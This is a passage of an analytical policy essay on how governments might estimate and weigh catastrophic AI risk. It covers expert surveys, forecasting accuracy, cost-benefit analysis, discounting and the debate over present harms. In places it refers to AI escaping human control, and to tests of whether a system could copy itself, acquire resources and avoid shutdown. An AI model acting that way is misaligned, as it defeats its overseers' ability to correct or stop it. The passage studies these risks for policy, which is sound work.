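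This doesn't mean the two categories have merged. A long blackout could kill thousands of people and cost many billions of pounds, but most of the country would survive it. A cyberattack would threaten humanity only if something more happened, such as an AI system gaining lasting control over weapons or essential supplies. Narayan's objection about the number of steps still applies.

The remedies also overlap only partly. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is safer from criminals, foreign spies and escaped AI agents. But a safeguard that blocks harmful requests from customers does not protect against the developer's own system acting without a request, and better cyber security would not prevent biased decisions, job losses or an engineered pandemic.

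Cyber risk may also get more than its share of official attention because it is relatively easy to test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can build a network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack succeeds. It can't safely do the same with a pandemic, and a laboratory test can't show how a society behaves after ten years of dependence on AI. AISI cautions that the doubling time for cyber tasks may not apply exactly to other fields. Money spent on cyber defence now reduces several risks at once, but biosecurity, research on controlling AI and help for displaced workers still need their own budgets.

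## Can expert surveys supply the missing probabilities?

AISI can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but no test shows how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and British officials have not published an estimate. Researchers outside government have asked experts for estimates. The answers range from below 0.1% to above 60%, largely because the researchers asked about very different events.

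### Turning opinions into numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. A careful organiser defines the event and the deadline, asks each expert separately and records how unsure each one is. If experts estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will kill more than 50 people before 2031, anyone can check their estimates against what happened once 2031 arrives, which isn't possible with answers to a vague question such as "How dangerous is AI?"

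The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, adds feedback. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see everyone else's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor without repercussions. The method is good at removing disagreements that come from misreading the question. But when a group converges, the agreement alone doesn't show whether its members have become more accurate or have just conformed to one another.

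RAND's own researchers, in their 2024 assessment for Homeland Security, doubted that such surveys would be adequate for AI.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study that MIT FutureTech ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took extra precautions, and then assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the first assumption, they gave the worst level an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

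| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no extra precautions | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are means, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. If nine experts answer 2% and a tenth answers 90%, the mean is 10.8%, although nearly all of them consider the risk small. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophic outcomes.

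The categories also overlap. If two companies raced to release a model, regulators failed to stop them and terrorists used it to build a weapon, the disaster could count under at least four of the 24 categories. The risks are therefore far from independent, and the researchers warn readers not to combine them. If eighteen risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

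The respondents may also not be representative of experts in general. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Other experts volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers, and respondents rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. The researchers acknowledge both problems, and note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record do.

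*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, states as fact that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. It adds that most established frameworks would treat such a risk as intolerable and require action. A footnote in the study itself, however, describes the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a convenient reference level. A regulator who applied an "intolerable" limit to these figures would be relying on them more than the footnote supports.

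### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which answers a new set of questions in each "wave". The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is based on Wave 9, which the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

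One question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Another question used a threshold of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, dying within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

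| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the same few weeks, the same panel put the chance of AI causing a disaster by 2050 at both 62% and 1–5%, and a newspaper could accurately quote either figure.

### "Or $100 billion"

These surveys group different harms together, so readers can't tell from a single probability which harm an expert had in mind. In the Delphi study, an outcome reaches the worst level of harm if it causes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage in any of eight other areas, such as privacy and democratic norms. An expert who saw a 20% chance of the financial loss and a 0.5% chance of the deaths could therefore give the same answer, 20%, as an expert who saw a 20% chance of the deaths.

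Everyday crime could come close to the financial threshold. In 2025, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI caused only part of those losses, but the Delphi scale does not require the losses to come from a single event. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

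The 18 risks above 10% are therefore poor evidence about mass death. They provide almost no evidence about extinction, because the top level also includes smaller catastrophes.

### What American security professionals expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American specialists, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, so the sample doesn't represent the whole profession. The work had support from the Future of Life Institute, which is behind a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

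Respondents were asked for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and their median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered at the low and high ends. The wording may explain some of this disagreement, because "outside human control" could describe an agent that escapes from a test for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever switch off.

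Respondents gave lower probabilities to worse events. Only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Most apparently think humanity would survive a loss of control.

The researchers also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. They report that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so this represents about 34 of the 111. Nine of them chose the same range for the risk and the limit, so the risk could still be lower than the limit within that range. The other 25 or so clearly thought the risk exceeded what they would accept. Of those asked for a limit, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

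### Is losing control of AI as likely as a pandemic?

*Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity Good Ancestors, describes a 2025 Australian survey in which 64 experts rated five AI threats using a method based on Britain's. They estimated the chance that, within five years, each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia, meaning more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in costs. Separately, they judged how bad the harm would be if it happened.

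The experts put the chance of loss of control at 10–20%. Their median judgement of the harm was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. The Strategist called this likelihood "far from a remote chance" and concluded that loss of control was comparable in likelihood and consequences to a pandemic, as rated in Britain's assessment.

A probability of 10–20% is "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick. Annex A used the same phrase to report many experts' view of an existential threat. An Australian minister could therefore be alarmed by the result while a British minister is reassured, even if both understand the number correctly.

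A more serious flaw in the comparison with a pandemic is that the 10–20% is the chance of at least ten deaths or a modest financial loss, whereas British officials estimate the likelihood of one specific, severe pandemic. A fair comparison would use the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, which must be lower unless every harmful case is catastrophic. The top impact band also groups an AI accident that kills 1,100 people with a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands.

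### How much the threshold matters

The table orders some of the results by the severity of the event.

| Event | Period | Answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control kills more than 9 people or costs over A$20 million in Australia | 5 years | 10–20% | Good Ancestors |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | To 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | To 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
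| AI kills more than 10 million people | To 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | 1% or 5%, depending on progress | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI causes human extinction | 50 years | Most respondents said under 1% | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |

The answers don't fall steadily down the table, since the periods, causes and respondents differ as well as the events.

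The choice of respondents matters most for the worst outcomes. Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel roughly agreed about the event with 50 deaths. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety community, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, though that outcome is broader and the respondents had chosen to work on the problem.

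Small changes in wording can matter even more. When asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe, members of the public gave a median answer of 5% to one version of the question and 1 in 15 million to another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they offered and in whether they asked for percentages or odds. Experts are probably less suggestible, but few people, expert or not, have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

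### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such estimates. They accept that any existential risk is partly speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But governments have to set priorities, and they spend little on preparing for an alien invasion, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs some justification before governments use it to give a risk higher priority, and they find none of the usual kinds of justification for estimates of existential risk from AI.

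An insurer can justify a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as last year's crash records for 20-year-old drivers. Nobody has a comparable set of civilisations that built highly capable AI, and possible substitutes, such as past technologies or extinct species, differ from AI in ways that could completely change the estimate.

When there are no past cases, scientists can sometimes derive a probability from theory. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cites the precedent of Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This precedent supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than the survey's. Compton's colleagues understood enough physics to calculate whether a fireball would lose heat faster than it produced it, but no accepted theory predicts what goals a very capable AI system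 would pursue, or how companies and governments would respond to it.

The remaining option is to rely on judgement. People can trust a weather forecaster's judgement because they can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather, but this works badly for rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, penalises forecasters by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01 to the penalty on average. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, although the estimate is ten times too high. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate every remote danger tenfold. If extinction happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

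### Scoring forecasters on nearer questions

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and so has a professional interest in the answer. She argues, among other things, that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. A percentage with a deadline can be scored against what happens, which is impossible for a vague claim like "AI may transform science."

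Ministers can also judge experts by their forecasts of events other than disasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median LEAP expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians can establish whether and when each has been solved. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens by the deadline and 0.36 if it doesn't. One such result proves little, but if many events happened well before the panel expected them, ministers would have good reason to think that the panel underestimates the speed of progress.

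The panel also makes forecasts that anyone can check soon. Its median expert expects losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete and again answered a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question shows whether experts change their minds as evidence arrives, even when the outcome won't be known for years.

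Expert surveys can supply these probabilities only if organisers define the event precisely. In one survey, experts gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

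However, skill on near questions may not carry over to distant ones. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all AI specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about a twentieth. Most of their disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030, so scoring their earlier forecasts could not settle it.

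### Terrorism, war and unstated numbers

Governments already act on probabilities based on judgment. British officials score the likelihood of terrorist attacks for the national risk register without a formula, and intelligence analysts make a similar judgment when they call an invasion "likely". A government that rejected every estimate that lacked a firm statistical basis would have to give up much of its security planning.

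This is a good reply to a blanket ban on judgement, but terrorism is an easier case than extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that analysts can extrapolate from records of past terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths from AI to establish a reliable trend. Extrapolating from them would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, and would describe today's AI instead of the future systems that people worry about. The precedent therefore supports probabilities based on judgement much better for AI-assisted attacks in the next two years than for an AI takeover in the 2040s.

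Ministers who decline to give a probability may still imply one through their decisions. Suppose that a £100 million programme would halve the chance of a £1 trillion disaster. A minister who rejects it because the disaster is too improbable to justify the cost is treating the chance as below 1 in 5,000. If she stated that figure, other people could challenge it. She therefore needs an estimate, but it doesn't follow that a survey can give her a good one.

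A weak estimate can do harm when it is quoted outside the survey. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares the risk that experts see in AI with five Dreamliner crashes a day, or 1,500 deaths a day at roughly 300 people per aircraft. AI is not killing people at that rate, so the comparison presumably averages over possible futures, in most of which far fewer people die. The "4,000 times" figure depends on the experts' probability and would fall to 400 if that probability were ten times too high, yet it reads like a measurement. Noetel is also the corresponding author of the Delphi study, whose caveats are much more careful.

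### Which parts of the objection survive

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that probability estimates for extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. The available estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more depending on whom researchers ask, and no record of past forecasts shows which group to believe. The median from any one group is therefore not a sound basis for a finance ministry's budget.

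The objection is much weaker for smaller and nearer events. Forecasts of AI incidents that kill 50 people, rising losses from fraud and restrictions on new models can be checked within a few years, and forecasters who do badly will lose credibility. Even an unreliable survey can show that experts disagree. A government that sees answers ranging from 0.12% to 20% learns that experts don't generally support either confident dismissal or confident alarm.

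The authors' own advice also requires some judgement about probability. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". That would exclude expensive precautions that are worthwhile only if the danger is real. They also argued that restricting AI was likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it.

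Officials could get more from experts than any of these surveys did by asking about deaths and money separately. The Government Office for Science already consults dozens of experts for its papers. It could ask them for the chance that an AI system outside human control will kill more than 1,000 people in Britain within five years, publish every answer instead of only the median, and ask them again a year later.

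## Can cost-benefit analysis compare a small chance of extinction with everyday harm?

Even if ministers accepted a probability of extinction from an expert survey, they would still have to weigh that small chance against fraud that happens every year. Governments make similar comparisons for roads, medicines and flood defences by putting a money value on deaths and damage, multiplying by the probability and giving less weight to later harms. Officials can apply the same steps to extinction, but the result depends almost entirely on the probability they start with.

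### What a prevented death is worth

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. They may estimate a harm by its expected loss, which is its probability times its size, although HM Treasury concedes that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective".

Cost-benefit analysis accounts for deaths using the value of a prevented fatality, which is what society would pay for a small reduction in many people's risk of dying, not the value of a person's life. *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives* (Coverdale, 2026), a software manual, gives the Department for Transport's figure for 2024 as £2.153 million. If a safer junction cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death a year on average. At the official value, that is worth £21.53 per person.

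The figure covers lost output, medical costs, the victim's lost enjoyment of life and the grief of relatives, according to Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs*. Other governments use different values. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends A$5.9 million in Australia, and the US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million.

### Extinction against fraud

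The following calculation is an illustration, not an official estimate. Britain has about 69 million people, so at £2.153 million each, everyone's death would be a loss of about £149 trillion, roughly 50 times the country's annual output. The Home Office estimated that fraud against individuals in England and Wales cost at least £6.8 billion in the year to March 2020. Because the fraud figure covers one year, the comparison has to use the chance of extinction in one year.

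| Chance of extinction in a year | Expected loss in Britain | Compared with fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £149 billion | 22 times as large |
| 1 in 22,000 | £6.8 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 1 million | £149 million | About a 46th |
| 1 in 1 billion | £149,000 | Negligible |

Extinction is a larger expected loss than fraud only if its yearly chance is above about 1 in 22,000, and nobody can measure the chance well enough to know whether it is. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or an expected yearly loss of £7 billion, almost the same as the loss from fraud. The median AI expert's estimate of 3% gives an expected yearly loss of £58 billion.

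The value assigned to a life matters much less than the probability of extinction. If Britain used the American figure of roughly £10 million, the dividing line would move by a factor of five, to about 1 in 100,000. Serious people disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred or more.

The table compares the total size of the two problems, but ministers choosing between programmes need to know how much harm each programme would prevent. Suppose £100 million a year would cut fraud by 5%, saving £340 million. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, spending the same money on controlling AI would have to reduce that chance by about 23% to do as much good. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, a reduction of only 0.23% would be enough.

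### Can the official value stretch that far?

HM Treasury intends the official value for small changes in risk, not for emergencies or rescues. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death is still fairly small for each person, and avoiding it is worth £2,153 per resident at that value, which many people could pay. Avoiding a 10% chance would be worth £215,300 each, which is more than most people have. The method is therefore more reliable for the low probabilities in the table than for the high ones that some AI researchers give.

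The calculation also excludes the deaths of more than eight billion people outside the United Kingdom, because the Green Book counts only social value to UK residents. It leaves out the generations who would never be born and the loss of everything people have built. It overcounts in one respect, since the official value includes the grief of surviving relatives and extinction would leave none. That correction is small compared with the omissions, so £149 trillion is best read as a low estimate of what extinction would cost.

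### Discounting

Officials also give less weight to harms that happen later. At a discount rate *r*, a loss *t* years away has a present value of

present value = loss ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Britain changed its discount rates on 28 October 2026, after the economists Freeman and Groom independently reviewed them in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). Coverdale lists the new rates as 3% a year for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. The Treasury considers discounting beyond year 125 "not an analytically meaningful technique".

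American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Biden administration cut the rate for discounting future costs and benefits to 2%, from the 3% and 7% in the 2003 guidance, according to the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024). The Trump administration rescinded the Biden guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies therefore use 3% and 7% again, though the 2003 rules let them add a lower rate when a regulation affects future generations.

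| Present value of a £100 loss | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, current rates | £74 | £41 | £7.80 |
| United States, 3% | £74 | £41 | £5.20 |
| United States, 7% | £51 | £13 | £0.12 |

At a 7% discount rate, a disaster in the 2120s hardly counts. But the AI catastrophes that worry experts most could happen within 10 or 20 years, and over that period, choosing 3% instead of 7% changes the present value of the harm by a factor of about two at most. The discount rate therefore matters much more to the argument about distant generations than to the comparison with fraud.

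Discounting also reduces the value of preventing future deaths by less than the table suggests. The Treasury raises the value of a prevented fatality every year in line with inflation and real income growth, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. If real incomes grow by 1.5% a year, preventing a death in 30 years counts for about 64% as much as preventing one today, not 41%.

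### Extinction inside the discount rate

Until October 2026, the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate included one percentage point for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. In a separate thinkpiece, Freeman and Groom pointed out that that point combined very different risks, from the failure of a single project to the possibility that society would no longer exist to enjoy the benefits. Officials therefore used the chance of extinction as a reason to value the future less, and so to invest less in it.

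Freeman and Groom found that the percentage point in the old guidance covered existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk of obsolescence, without specifying how much each contributed. It therefore shouldn't be read as an official estimate of extinction risk. If all of it had stood for extinction, it would have implied a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but justified it instead on the grounds that most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well.

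For the same reason, they wanted a lower rate of 1.5% for projects that work like insurance, such as those dealing with pandemics, war and the largest terrorist attacks. A pandemic programme is worth little in most years and a great deal in a disaster, when people are poorer and each pound of benefit matters more. A programme to contain an escaped AI system that was disrupting payments and power supplies would fit the description well. Under their proposal, £100 of benefit in 30 years would count as £64 instead of £41.

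The Treasury does not seem to have adopted this exception. Under the new guidance, which Coverdale quotes, officials "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals", and Coverdale gives only one schedule.

### Spending more without counting future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes. They were responding to longtermism, the view that the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They thought a democracy could not base its policy on this view. If trillions of future lives are at stake, a government should impose almost any sacrifice on present citizens for a slight reduction in risk, and voters would not accept that.

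Their alternative counts only people alive today. They suggested that the United States could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. With about 330 million Americans, that would save 330,000 lives on average, at around $1.2 million each. American regulators routinely approve measures that cost several times as much per life saved.

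This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses spending to prevent extinction as a concern only for philosophers. Longtermism and cost-benefit analysis still differ in places. A longtermist might build remote shelters so that a few thousand people could restart civilisation, but the shelters would save so few people alive today that they would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund some such projects, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay, because citizens care about the future.

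The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the programme would reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. Engineers can check a road safety estimate by counting crashes before and after they rebuild a junction, but nobody can check this assumption that way. If the same $400 billion reduced the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, each life saved would cost about $120 million instead of $1.2 million, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

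### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He reasons that if AI poses a risk at least that large, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile.

He also based an estimate on the value placed on a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to more than 5% of output a year. Britain's official value is much lower, so the same calculation gives £21,530 per person, or around 2.5% of output a year.

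Those sums assume that the money removes the risk completely. Jones's model drops this assumption. In simplified form, society chooses spending *x* out of income *y* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *V*

Here *u* is the benefit people get from what they consume today, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of catastrophe after spending *x*, and *V* is the value of surviving. Spending more reduces consumption now but improves the chance of surviving. Society should keep spending until the last pound buys a reduction in risk worth exactly one pound.

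Jones tried many combinations of risk, value of life and effectiveness of spending. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk could be justified in a wide range of cases, even if future generations are given no weight. For Britain, 1% would be about £30 billion.

The result depends on the size of the risk and how fast it falls with spending. If extra money hardly reduces the risk, the best amount to spend in the model is zero, even when the risk is large. The AI Security Institute's directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, which could mean that research is badly underfunded or that money can't buy much safety yet. Jones's model can't show which is true, and a government that went straight to £30 billion might waste most of it. A smaller programme could show how far extra money reduces the risk.

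### When the average has no limit

These calculations all use a single probability and a single size of loss. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman considered the case where neither is known. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss is infinite if the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size increases (a "fat tail") and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

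Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills at least 10,000, and so on, with the chance falling tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. Events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people then add about 23 expected deaths a year, and so does each later tenfold range. If the death toll has no upper limit, expected deaths are infinite.

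A disaster in Britain could kill at most the country's 69 million people. Suppose the chance of one that kills at least 1,000 is 1% a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times less likely, the expected toll is about 121 deaths a year, and more than 80% of it comes from disasters that kill over 10,000. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster a hundred times less likely, the expected toll is only 20 deaths a year, and 90% of it comes from disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. Officials would have reason to concentrate on the most extreme disasters under the first pattern and to ignore them under the second, but decades of experience with smaller disasters could not reliably show which pattern is right.

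The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and Weitzman accepted that a limit on the possible loss makes the answer finite. Valuing extinction at £149 trillion sets such a limit. The theorem is still a reason to distrust precise estimates for AI, because a small change in an assumption about events nobody has seen can change the expected loss many times over. HM Treasury makes a similar but more modest point, that ordinary measures of uncertainty often fail to capture "tail risks" such as a pandemic.

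### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews American regulations, has considered when governments should stop averaging across possible outcomes and use the maximin rule instead. Under that rule, officials choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad.

Sunstein thinks the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, is usually a poor one, because someone who followed it every day would never cross a road. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that it can make sense when officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not cost too much.

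AI meets the second condition if extinction is possible at all. It is less clear whether AI meets the first, since experts do give probabilities, but these differ so much that a minister could fairly call them unknown. Whether the third is met depends on the policy. Testing models before release costs little compared with what is at stake, so maximin supports it. A permanent ban on more capable AI could cost trillions of pounds in lost growth, and it has its own worst case, such as a deadly pandemic that an AI-developed vaccine would have stopped. Sunstein has long made this objection to the precautionary principle, arguing that precautions create risks too, so a rule that forbids all serious risks forbids every option.

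### Would tiny probabilities take over the budget?

The main objection to using expected loss is that a large enough disaster can justify spending no matter how unlikely it is. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even though he is almost certainly lying. A government that reasoned this way might give all its money to whichever lobby described the largest catastrophe.

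An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can largely handle this comparison because it caps the loss from extinction at £149 trillion. A 1 in a billion chance of extinction is then an expected loss of about £149,000 a year, enough to pay two or three officials. The expected loss can be far larger if the analysis includes future people. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁵ future lives, each valued at the British rate without discounting, the same chance is an expected loss of more than £2 trillion, well above the British government's annual spending. Shulman and Thornley avoid this result by counting only people alive today, though critics can fairly object that this ignores people who matter.

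Some philosophers would instead ignore any probability below a cut-off, say 1 in a million. People do something similar in daily life, but the result depends on how officials divide up the risk. A thousand separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, fall below the cut-off, but their combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. Officials would have to add up related routes before applying the rule, and it isn't obvious where to stop adding.

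Another reply is that officials should mark down estimates that rest on thin arguments. When they choose the most alarming of many uncertain estimates, they tend to choose one that is too high, just as a company that picks the lowest of many bids often picks a builder who has underestimated the job. Marking down would reduce many estimates of AI risk, but it wouldn't reduce them all to zero, because some of the inputs, such as the rapid growth in AI's hacking ability, now come from government tests.

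Most people who worry about extinction from AI put the chance at 1% or 10%, which is not tiny, so the expected loss is huge on any method. The dispute is over whether those estimates are right, and the objection to relying on tiny probabilities does not address that.

### The sum that officials have not done

The British assessments, from the 2023 papers to the 2026 scenarios, do not contain this calculation, and neither do the American ones by NIST, RAND or the intelligence agencies. The calculation requires a numerical probability of extinction from AI, and none of these assessments gives one.

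The official phrases for likelihood are too broad to provide the probability that cost-benefit analysis needs. At Treasury values, a "remote chance" of extinction means an expected loss of anywhere from nothing to £7.4 trillion. Even the lowest likelihood band in the national risk register gives an expected loss of anywhere from nothing to almost £300 billion.

The Treasury's rules also let officials avoid this calculation in some cases. HM Treasury accepts that it is hard to put a money value on what defence contributes to security, so departments usually set an objective and compare the cost of different ways to reach it. It lists cyber security under the same heading as defence. The science department could treat control of AI the same way, for example by looking for the cheapest way to ensure that operators can shut down any model within an hour. But somebody would still have to decide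 how much that objective was worth, and whether the money should go to fraud victims instead.

HM Treasury already tells officials to calculate a more useful figure, the switching value, which is how far a key assumption would have to change before an option stopped being value for money. Suppose a programme costs £100 million a year and would cut the annual chance of extinction by a tenth. Using the official value of a prevented death, its benefits would exceed its cost if that chance is above about 1 in 150,000. A department could publish this threshold without claiming to know the actual chance of extinction.

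## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

A pound spent on preventing a remote catastrophe can't also go to fraud victims, so efforts to prevent extinction and everyday harm compete in any budget. Many critics think talk of extinction does further damage by affecting which harms officials notice, whom they invite to advise them and how long they feel able to put off regulation.

### The critics' case

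*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes an open letter that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories, who included the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, called the summit a "closed door event". They said it focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people whom algorithms had already fired or unfairly profiled for loans.

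A two-day summit can fit only a limited number of subjects and guests. A trade union that isn't invited can't get the dismissal of workers by algorithm onto the agenda, and the companies attending have little reason to raise it.

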